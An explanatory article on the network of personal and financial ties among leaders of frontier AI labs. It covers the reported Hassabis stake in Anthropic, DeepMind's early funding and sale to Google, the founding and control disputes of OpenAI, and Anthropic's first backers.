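# The tight-knit leadership of the AI industry after the report of Demis Hassabis's investment in Anthropic

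## What was reported in May 2026 and what Semafor made of it

On 19 May 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* that Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had been an early personal investor in Anthropic. The two companies compete directly, and both are among the handful of frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The report drew new attention to the relationships among the people who lead these labs, several of whom have known one another for ten years or more. Some founded companies together and later became rivals, while others worked for the same employer or invested their own money in a colleague's venture. The news site Semafor took the report as a sign that a few closely connected people hold power over the industry.

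Five men appear in Semafor's account. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and later won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. He stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 but stayed with the company, as Bonk reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Dario Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he previously worked at Google Brain, then a separate Google research lab from DeepMind, and at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research.

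Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI. In May 2026 he ran Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015 and then fell out with him. By December 2025 Musk was competing with OpenAI through his own company, xAI, according to Ma (2025) in *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers*.

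### The Financial Times report

Unnamed people "familiar with the matter" told the Financial Times that Hassabis had been an angel investor in Anthropic, meaning that he put his own money into the young company in return for shares. Nobody had disclosed the stake before. The newspaper cited no documents or named sources for the claim, so readers have to rely on its judgment of its sources. Other outlets repeated the story without adding documents or named sources. *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder*, an article by Jones for the business site Sherwood News, attributes the claim to the Financial Times and does not independently confirm it.

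Besides Anthropic, Hassabis had invested in Inflection AI, which Suleyman launched before joining Microsoft in 2024; Ineffable Intelligence, founded by his longtime colleague David Silver; and Entrepreneurs First, a startup incubator. The Financial Times stated these three investments as fact, without attributing them to anonymous sources. Successful founders often back friends and former colleagues, and these investments fit that pattern. Anthropic fits it less well, since Amodei had come from OpenAI and Anthropic competed with the company Hassabis ran.

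The newspaper focused on Hassabis's reach. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneurs First, told it that Hassabis had "a huge amount of soft power at Google and beyond". Soft power is influence through attraction and example, without orders or payment. Clifford found it striking how easily Hassabis's protégés could raise capital, and in support the newspaper counted more than a dozen companies that former DeepMind researchers had founded since 2021. It also pointed to promotions inside Google, where Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, had become chief AI architect, and Pushmeet Kohli, who had led research including AlphaFold, had become chief scientist at Google Cloud.

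Clifford is well placed to judge but not impartial, because he is a longtime associate of Hassabis and his own company took Hassabis's money. Still, his remark has a basis in fact. Investors treat time at DeepMind as a mark of quality, and Hassabis shaped what people learned there. Tantum Collins, a former DeepMind researcher who was starting a company in London, credited him with teaching a disciplined way of choosing research and business priorities. Hassabis can have this kind of influence without controlling what his former staff do next.

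### What remains unknown about the stake

The Financial Times did not report how much Hassabis invested, when, at what price or on what terms. The word "early" narrows the date only a little, since Anthropic was founded in 2021. The newspaper also did not report whether Google knew of the investment or had approved it.

Whether Hassabis still held the shares in May 2026 is also unclear. The newspaper wrote that he "was" an angel investor in Anthropic and that he "is" one in businesses founded by former colleagues. The change of tense may or may not be significant, because the same article refers to a "stake" that highlights his growing influence. Early investors do sometimes sell. *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026) reports that Ian Hogarth, one of Anthropic's first backers, sold his shares and missed a gain of at least ten million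 dollars.

Much more is public about Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and another early investor in Anthropic. He put tens of millions of dollars into the company's Series A, its first large funding round, and owned about 1 percent of it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). An outsider can use those figures to estimate what Schmidt stood to gain and how many votes he might have, but no such estimate is possible for Hassabis.

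The only company statement in the Financial Times report praises the new ventures of Google DeepMind's alumni and does not mention the investment in Anthropic. Hassabis spoke to Semafor on the day the report appeared, a few hours after Google's annual developer conference, but the published article covers AI agents, robotics and drug discovery, not the stake. He spoke to Semafor again in June, at an advertising festival in Cannes. *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), published by a transcript site, lists ten questions from that conversation, and none concerns Anthropic's shares. Hassabis, Google and Anthropic are not known to have commented on the stake in the months that followed, though they may have.

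### What an angel stake confers

An angel investor usually gets shares, or a contract that turns into shares at the next funding round. The holding is normally a minority stake, too small to control the company, and it shrinks in percentage terms each time the company issues new shares to later investors. If an angel starts with a fraction *s* of the company, and each later round *i* creates new shares amounting to a fraction *d<sub>i</sub>* of the enlarged total, the angel who buys no more is left with

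*s* × (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *d<sub>n</sub>*).

Suppose an angel investor buys 0.1 percent of a company, and five later rounds each add new shares equal to 15 percent of the enlarged company. The investor ends up with about 0.044 percent. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $900 billion when the Financial Times published its report, and at that valuation the stake would be worth roughly $400 million. If every share had equal voting rights, it would carry less than one vote in two thousand. A stake can therefore make its owner very rich but give them almost no say. Anthropic's early shares did become valuable. The company sold stock to the public at $83 a share in November 2026, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026).

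Seats on the board of directors usually go to founders and to investors who lead large funding rounds, because they have the bargaining power to ask for one, though even they often don't get one. After Anthropic's listing, only one outside investor sat on its board, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (Ciobanu, 2026). An angel investor can negotiate for more than shares, such as an advisory role or regular financial information, so the missing terms of Hassabis's investment matter. There is no report that he had any such right.

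Informal influence is harder to rule out. Founders ask experienced backers for advice, and a famous early investor can attract others. Someone in Hassabis's position could have helped Anthropic in both ways without any formal rights, but no published account describes him doing so. For as long as he held the shares, he had a financial interest in a competitor's success. That raises the question of a conflict of interest with his job at Google, which is separate from whether he had power over Anthropic.

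A personal tie is a documented link between two people who founded a company together or worked together, or one of whom invested in the other's company. A company tie is a link between two firms, such as a shareholding or a supply contract, and may involve no personal link between their leaders. Hassabis's investment was a personal tie to Amodei. Google's own investment in Anthropic, which ran to billions of dollars and came with a cloud computing partnership, was a company tie, and the Financial Times explicitly described it as separate. The sums suggest that the company tie was far more important commercially. But Google could have made that investment even if Hassabis and Amodei had never met, so it is weak evidence of how close the two men were.

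### Hassabis and Amodei on each other

The Financial Times added that Amodei considers Hassabis a role model. It attributed this to "people close to the company", meaning Anthropic, and did not quote Amodei himself. His public remarks about Hassabis are warm, but they sound more like a colleague's than a pupil's. When he rejected the idea that nobody in AI trusts anybody, he gave Hassabis as his counterexample, saying "I've known him for 15 years". The Executive Brief, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, also reported him saying that the two had worked together on a number of issues. They knew each other well before Anthropic existed, so the investment cannot have created the relationship.

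The fullest public record of the two together is the World Economic Forum's transcript of their conversation at Davos in January 2026, four months before the report. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, likened it to hosting the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Amodei said that Google and Anthropic had both had a good year because researchers led them, and that he had talked with Hassabis about the risks of AI many times. Hassabis assumed several times that Amodei agreed with him, for example on minimum international safety standards. Neither mentioned an investment. They do not seem to have been close, since Hassabis was surprised to learn on stage that they shared a favourite film.

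They also disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and how it would affect jobs. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, perhaps a little longer, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. In a Bloomberg interview the same week, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Hassabis rejected Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also said he was on good terms with nearly all the heads of the leading labs and mentioned close work with Anthropic on safety and security.

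At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer slower progress. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could slow down, Amodei replied that rivals in other countries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the race would be one "between me and Demis", and he was "very confident that we can work out" that competition. He was publicly saying that, under the right conditions, he and a rival could settle the pace of development between them. He was speaking hypothetically and described no arrangement, but his remark is better evidence that a personal relationship might one day affect a major decision than anything known about the shares.

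Relations with OpenAI were much cooler. *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, in the newsletter Sources, reported that Hassabis, when asked about OpenAI's plan to test advertisements in ChatGPT, suggested that OpenAI might need more revenue. A day later, in a separate interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had no need to make money from a billion free users. Nothing indicates that the two coordinated their remarks. The Executive Brief noted that Altman, on a podcast in April, objected to the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI.

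### Semafor's five sentences

The Financial Times reported that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic. Semafor's five-sentence item on the report opens by repeating this and adding that it underscores "the concentration of power at the top of the AI industry". That interpretation is Semafor's own, whereas the Financial Times had written about Hassabis's growing influence.

Concentration of power is the degree to which important decisions rest with few people whom others cannot easily overrule. A person can gain influence while decisions spread to more people, as when a respected scientist's students leave to run their own laboratories. Power can also be highly concentrated among rivals who have never met. An angel stake with no known control rights is evidence that two leaders had a link, but it is very little evidence about who can overrule them.

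Semafor's next sentence cites a Financial Times figure on companies founded by former DeepMind researchers, alongside Suleyman's post at Microsoft. Suleyman is a good example of a lasting connection. He told Bloomberg in December 2025, as Ma reported, that he and Hassabis remained good friends and that he was also in regular contact with Altman and Amodei. The start-ups are more ambiguous. They show how widely people from one laboratory have spread, but each new company with its own money and management also adds another set of decision-makers. Whether the start-ups concentrate or disperse power depends on who funds them and whether they can compete with the largest labs, and Semafor addressed neither point.

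Semafor then reports, citing the Financial Times, that Amodei considers Hassabis a role model. It omits that the newspaper got this from unnamed people around Anthropic, so a reader of Semafor alone could easily think Amodei had said it to a reporter.

Semafor's fourth sentence went beyond the Financial Times report, which mentions neither Musk nor Altman. Semafor conceded that not all relationships among AI leaders are respectful and gave Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI as the example, but counted "even that" as evidence of a tight-knit world. It is fair to take the lawsuit as evidence that these leaders know one another. People seldom fight so bitterly over a company they have no history with, and according to Jones, Hassabis himself came up repeatedly in testimony and court documents. The lawsuit is much weaker evidence about power. If friendship and enmity both count as signs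 of a tight-knit group, the term can only mean that its members know one another, not that they act together, because a lawsuit between two of them is evidence against that.

In the last sentence, Semafor notes that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together in 2015 and calls their dispute "a family squabble within the new AI aristocracy". The founding is a fact, but "family" and "aristocracy" suggest a closed circle with inherited rank. Semafor offered no evidence for that in the item, such as a count of newcomers or a comparison with other industries. Senior people in many specialised fields share former employers and investors, so such links in AI are unremarkable until someone shows that they are unusually dense or that they change what companies do.

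Jones drew a more modest conclusion from the same facts, that the investment was a shrewd personal bet by a man who stood to gain whichever lab came out ahead. This reading makes no claim about who runs the industry. It is compatible with Semafor's, since someone who makes a private bet may also belong to a powerful circle, and the investment alone is not enough to favor one reading over the other.

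### Three claims in one

Semafor's argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

*The leaders are few.* Whether this is true depends on whom one counts. Semafor named five men, all of whom have led or founded Western AI companies, but a list of famous people who know one another cannot show that nobody else matters. Semafor's item does not mention the leaders of the top Chinese companies, which Hassabis said were perhaps only six months behind the frontier in a January 2026 interview summarised by Stellar Moments.

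*The leaders have ties to one another.* Five people make ten possible pairs, and on the facts given so far, four of those pairs have a personal tie as defined above. Hassabis and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, and Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI. Amodei worked under Altman at OpenAI, and Hassabis invested in Amodei's company, if the Financial Times' sources are right. Suleyman's regular conversations with Altman and Amodei do not count, since a tie requires a shared company, shared work or an investment. The early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI may add further pairs. Ties also differ in strength and can sour, so counting them doesn't show whether the people involved still cooperate.

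The most serious claim, and the hardest to establish, is that the ties give the leaders joint power. For this to be true, the leaders must be able to use their connections to bring about or block something important that they could not manage as strangers, and governments, shareholders, customers and competitors must be unable to stop them easily. An agreement between labs on the pace of development would be strong evidence, as would proof that a personal stake had led one company to treat another leniently. Amodei's remark at Davos shows that he thought an understanding with Hassabis was possible under certain conditions. Musk's relations with Altman are evidence against the claim, because Musk had helped to found OpenAI but still ended up suing to change its course, and he lost.

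## DeepMind, OpenAI and their first backers, 2010 to 2018

Musk put money into two AI labs before he started his own, and he fell out with the leaders of both. The first was DeepMind, founded by Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg. Suleyman had been a boyhood friend of Hassabis's younger brother, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a biography of Hassabis. Legg had earned his doctorate at the university in Lugano, Switzerland. The three founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Hardly anyone would fund that in 2010, because half a century of research had produced nothing close to it.

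### Thiel's and Musk's money

DeepMind found its first large investor through people who already took AGI seriously. One of them, the self-taught AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, places their first conversation at the Singularity Conference in San Francisco, a gathering of AI enthusiasts. In his account at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Hassabis talked to Thiel, a keen chess player, about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company, and Thiel invited him home the next day to hear the pitch.

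Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby said that the money bought roughly half of DeepMind, a very low price, but that Hassabis had no other offer.

Hassabis also met Musk through Thiel's circle, at a conference that Founders Fund organised around 2012. Thiel and Musk had both helped to found PayPal, and the fund had invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said that a colony on Mars would save humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow people there, which Musk had not thought of. Metz and colleagues write that Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Huxiu puts the sum at $5 million.

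By late 2012 Thiel had lost interest, thinking DeepMind too expensive and AI too mainstream, according to *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography. Friends of friends in California had got DeepMind started, but Huxiu reports that $13.6 million of its largest funding round, $25 million in 2013, came from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also joined the later rounds. In what appears to be his own comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's final stake at about 1 percent.

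British company records show who owned DeepMind when it was sold in January 2014. The share counts below come from *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Pulse Nigeria, and the percentages are calculated from the total of 16,406,358 shares.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
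| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

Thiel's fund held more shares than any one founder, although the three founders together held slightly more than the fund. Luke Nosek represented the fund on the board, but a DeepMind spokesperson said that the founders always had a majority of the seats. If Thiel did start with about half the company, later funding rounds had cut his stake to little more than a quarter. Even as the largest shareholder, he could not direct the company alone, and Musk, who held 3 percent, had less influence than Thiel.

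### The sale to Google

By the end of 2012, large companies were competing hard for the few people who knew how to build the new systems. Hinton and two of his students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, had formed a company with few assets besides themselves and put it up for auction. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind all bid. DeepMind, which had raised only $12 million since its founding, offered $10 million, Huxiu reports. Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but as the big companies started buying talent, he decided he had to sell.

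Accounts differ on how Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, learned of DeepMind. Huxiu credits Hinton, who thought highly of Hassabis, and adds that Page first met Hassabis at one of Musk's birthday parties. The *Book review* essay mentions that Musk had boasted to Page about his investment in DeepMind. If that is right, Musk helped bring about the sale he later tried to stop.

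Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg had Hassabis to dinner and spoke enthusiastically about AI, so Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, and Hassabis concluded that he had no special commitment to AI. Hassabis and his co-founders also required any buyer to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI DeepMind built. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept these conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by Legg's old university, USI, reported analysts' view that Google had offered the better terms. The two reports are compatible if "terms" covers more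 than the price.

Musk made a rival offer, proposing that either his car company Tesla or SpaceX buy DeepMind. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power. Hassabis has given much the same reason for choosing Google. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said he knew he was in some ways "underselling" but expected Google's computers to speed up the work.

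Google did not disclose what it paid. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. USI published a lower estimate, about $500 million, within weeks of the deal. The higher figures are more likely to be right, since Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively and the early reports had little to go on. If the price was $650 million and all shares earned the same, Musk received about $20 million for his stake, four times what Huxiu says he invested. Google bought every share, so Musk no longer had any part in DeepMind.

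### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

Hassabis tried to keep Musk involved by inviting him onto the new ethics board, which first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. By then Musk had agreed to help set up a competitor. On 25 May Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had written to him that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June Altman sent a plan for a new lab, and Musk answered, "Agree on all". Both exchanges are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

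According to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in the *Book review* essay, Hassabis later believed that Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had listened to DeepMind's plans at that meeting and then used them to double-cross him. The dates support part of the complaint, because Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board seven weeks after he had accepted Altman's outline, but they cannot show that he used anything he heard.

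Altman's proposal came before the July 2015 quarrel between Musk and Page that a better-known story gives as OpenAI's origin. The quarrel may still have made Musk more determined. Metz and colleagues write that Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party that month for favouring humans over digital forms of life, and that the two men soon stopped speaking. Fortune (2023), following Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates a similar argument to 2013. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk testified in 2025 that the friendship ended when he hired Sutskever away from Google.

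Both founders wanted to counter Google, and this was probably Musk's main motive. In November 2015 he insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The following April he told an aide that no single company or person should control AI and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." OpenAI received far less than it had announced. An OpenAI blog post that Fortune (2024) reported put Musk's donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million.

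Hassabis has offered another explanation, that OpenAI's founders wanted to do something similar after watching DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. The match may have encouraged them, but it cannot be why they began, because it took place in 2016 and Musk and Altman had announced OpenAI in December 2015.

Altman's first plan would also have given a small, connected group a great deal of power. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what that meant when it was unclear. The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By November Altman had replaced the idea with a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. A few weeks later he drafted a public statement that AI should "not be concentrated in the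 hands of the few".

OpenAI and DeepMind competed for the same researchers from the start. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make all of OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and that its people were cornering them at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers. Musk testified that Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had all tried to keep Sutskever.

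### OpenAI's founders on Hassabis

Hassabis comes up throughout the emails, usually as a threat. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever, writing also for his co-founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body meant to bring the industry together, to draw attention away from OpenAI.

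In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to use his influence over Hassabis, which she said he underestimated. She wrote that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk replied that he doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way". This matters for the claim that personal ties confer power, because Musk was well placed to judge his old connection to Hassabis and thought that using it to restrain a competitor would achieve little. By December he was telling his former colleagues that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it published that email in 2024, but PC Gamer found it in the later court exhibits.

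Competitors told one another all of this while they were trying to hire people and raise money. Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, called most of what they wrote about the lab "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder (2024). He said DeepMind had opened its doors to these people, Musk above all, and that they had abused its openness.

The fear had some basis. Hassabis thought that one careful project would be safer than a race, and he imagined gathering the best scientists in a single secluded place, as the Manhattan Project had done. Outsiders could see this as a plan to put one man in control of the technology. The emails contain no evidence that he wanted to rule anyone. According to Mallaby, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited his past work on the computer game *Evil Genius* as evidence.

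### Amodei's route from Google to OpenAI

According to his website, Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did further research at Stanford's medical school before becoming a senior research scientist at Google Brain. He probably joined OpenAI a little after December 2015. Metz and colleagues write that he was "on hand when OpenAI was born", but Musk's email that month congratulating the first staff does not list him. At OpenAI he set the overall direction of research and led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*.

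Amodei's time at Google does not by itself make him a former colleague of Hassabis, because Brain and DeepMind were so separate that, by Sutskever's estimate in 2017, DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors from Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI, which its founders had set up to compete with Google, grew partly by bringing in people who had worked on AI there, including Sutskever and Amodei.

### The dispute over control

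By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. It published that account while fighting a lawsuit in which Musk alleged that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so its framing should be treated with caution. But several of the most important emails also appear in court documents, and four people told Metz and colleagues that Musk had tried to take control in late 2017.

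On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats, giving him 57 percent of the votes. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 and perhaps 16 members. At 16, his four seats would carry 25 percent of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

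Musk's proposed rules made that last promise hard to rely on. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors, so he could have kept the board at that size, and kept his majority, for as long as he liked. Sutskever and Brockman had good reason to worry, although Musk was only sketching ideas in an email and said in it that he was very tired.

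A week later they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it made no sense to guard against a dictatorship by Hassabis while making one by Musk possible. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

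The dispute resumed about four months later, in January 2018, when Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who by then worked on AI at Tesla, suggested attaching the lab to the car company and using its revenue to pay for research. Musk endorsed the idea, but OpenAI's team did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board on 20 February. According to Rivlin (2025), Altman made a panicky call to Hoffman that year about Musk's discontent. Hoffman became one of the first investors in the for-profit arm that OpenAI announced in March 2019.

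### What the early ties led to

Only a few people in these years had both money and a serious interest in AGI, so one investor could connect several future rivals. Thiel had backed Hassabis, had founded PayPal with Musk and was a part-time partner at Altman's Y Combinator. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that he also discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman. AI research as a whole was spread much more widely. According to figures that Karpathy sent Musk in January 2018, Google submitted the most papers to one major conference, with 83, but Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT submitted 20 to 30 each.

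Musk's early investment in DeepMind, which Hassabis and Suleyman co-founded, adds two personal ties to the four already counted among Semafor's five men. Six of the ten possible pairs are now linked, and three of those include Musk. Musk and Amodei might be a seventh, since Amodei worked at OpenAI, which Musk co-chaired, but there is no evidence that they worked closely together.

Connections helped these men get things they wanted. Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to get OpenAI a large discount on cloud computing, PC Gamer reported. Sharing control was much harder. The ethics board did not keep Musk and Hassabis on the same side, and the 2017 talks ended with Musk's departure. Hassabis and Suleyman also spent three years trying to take DeepMind back out of Google, with a pledge of $1 billion from Hoffman, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing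 race*. Google, the legal owner, kept the company.

The broken relationships repeatedly led to new competitors. After Hassabis turned him down, Zuckerberg hired the researcher Yann LeCun to build Facebook's AI lab. After losing DeepMind, Musk helped found OpenAI, then left to pursue AI at Tesla and started xAI in 2023. Each new lab still depended on a very rich person or company, and OpenAI was using Google's computers as late as December 2018.

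OpenAI's one formal promise to cooperate was in its April 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Altman sent Musk the draft, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". But the promise bound only OpenAI, which would also have to judge whether a rival qualified. OpenAI's founders had spent two years telling one another that DeepMind, the most likely candidate, was a danger to the world.

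## Companies founded by former colleagues, 2019 to early 2026

Musk had already left OpenAI when it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. Amodei left in December 2020, and at the start of 2021 he founded Anthropic with six colleagues: his sister Daniela (formerly OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. By June, Anthropic had at least eleven former OpenAI employees, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

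The founders had long histories with one another. Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford that she had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, that Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and that she and her brother had managed the other five at OpenAI (McDowell, 2026). The group has stayed together, and all seven are listed as co-founders with joint voting rights in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

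### Why they left OpenAI

At first the founders said they had left OpenAI to focus on one research idea. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview recorded about a year after the founding, Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed with one another. They would train large AI models and do safety research on them. Her brother Dario said they had been pursuing this idea at OpenAI but wanted an organisation in which every strategic decision served it.

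As a language model grows, its average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. In Amodei's example, a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers correctly, while one with 100 billion got the sum right 70 or 80 percent of the time. Dangerous abilities might arrive just as suddenly, so Anthropic's founders wanted large models of their own to study, which made their kind of safety research very expensive.

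Amodei has since been much blunter. In a Bloomberg interview, transcribed in *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that there were valid disagreements about safety but that these alone were "not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he had seen dishonesty and could not trust people whose values were not what they claimed. He had made a similar charge in an earlier interview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, saying that although he led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and the release of models.

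Daniela Amodei still gives a gentler account of why she and her colleagues left OpenAI. Asked about it at Stanford, she said they were "running towards something" and not away from it.

The two explanations are compatible, since people who distrust those in charge have good reason to want their own organisation. Neither is neutral. In 2022 the founders were recruiting and raising money and had little to gain from a public quarrel. By 2026 OpenAI was Amodei's main competitor, and he had an interest in making it look bad. He described no specific incidents in the Bloomberg interview, but his complaint resembles the one OpenAI's board made when it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

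### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds. The table uses the company's announcements of both rounds, the first from 2021. The third row comes from *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, which Reuters compiled and KSL published.

| Round | Date | Amount | Led by | Other backers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research, "and others" |
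| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | Salesforce Ventures |

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit, is the only organisation among the named backers of the first two rounds. Three of the five people named in the second round came from one business group. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Nishad Singh was its head of engineering, and Ellison helped run its sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research.

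One reason individuals dominated is that professional investors mostly said no. Anjney Midha, an early backer, says he introduced the founders to 22 venture capital firms and 21 declined, most of them asking what GPT-3 was. He says the founders hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million. These details come from Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, an interview summary that runs several funding rounds together, so the figures may not be exact. The Twenty Minute VC, the podcast that interviewed him, also mentions the 21 refusals. Midha has an interest in a story in which he saw what others missed, but his account is plausible, since in early 2021 GPT-3 was less than a year old and the release of ChatGPT was almost two years away.

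Anthropic was also an unusual investment. It planned to spend heavily on computing, and Amodei said in the 2021 announcement that it expected to focus on research for the time being. A venture fund has to return money to its investors within a set period, usually about ten years. People investing their own money can wait longer or accept a loss, particularly if they care about something besides profit.

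Tallinn told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he regarded advanced AI as a threat and invested in AI startups to "displace money that doesn't care". He had met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and saw him regularly during Amodei's years at OpenAI. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately. Semafor described both men as believers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

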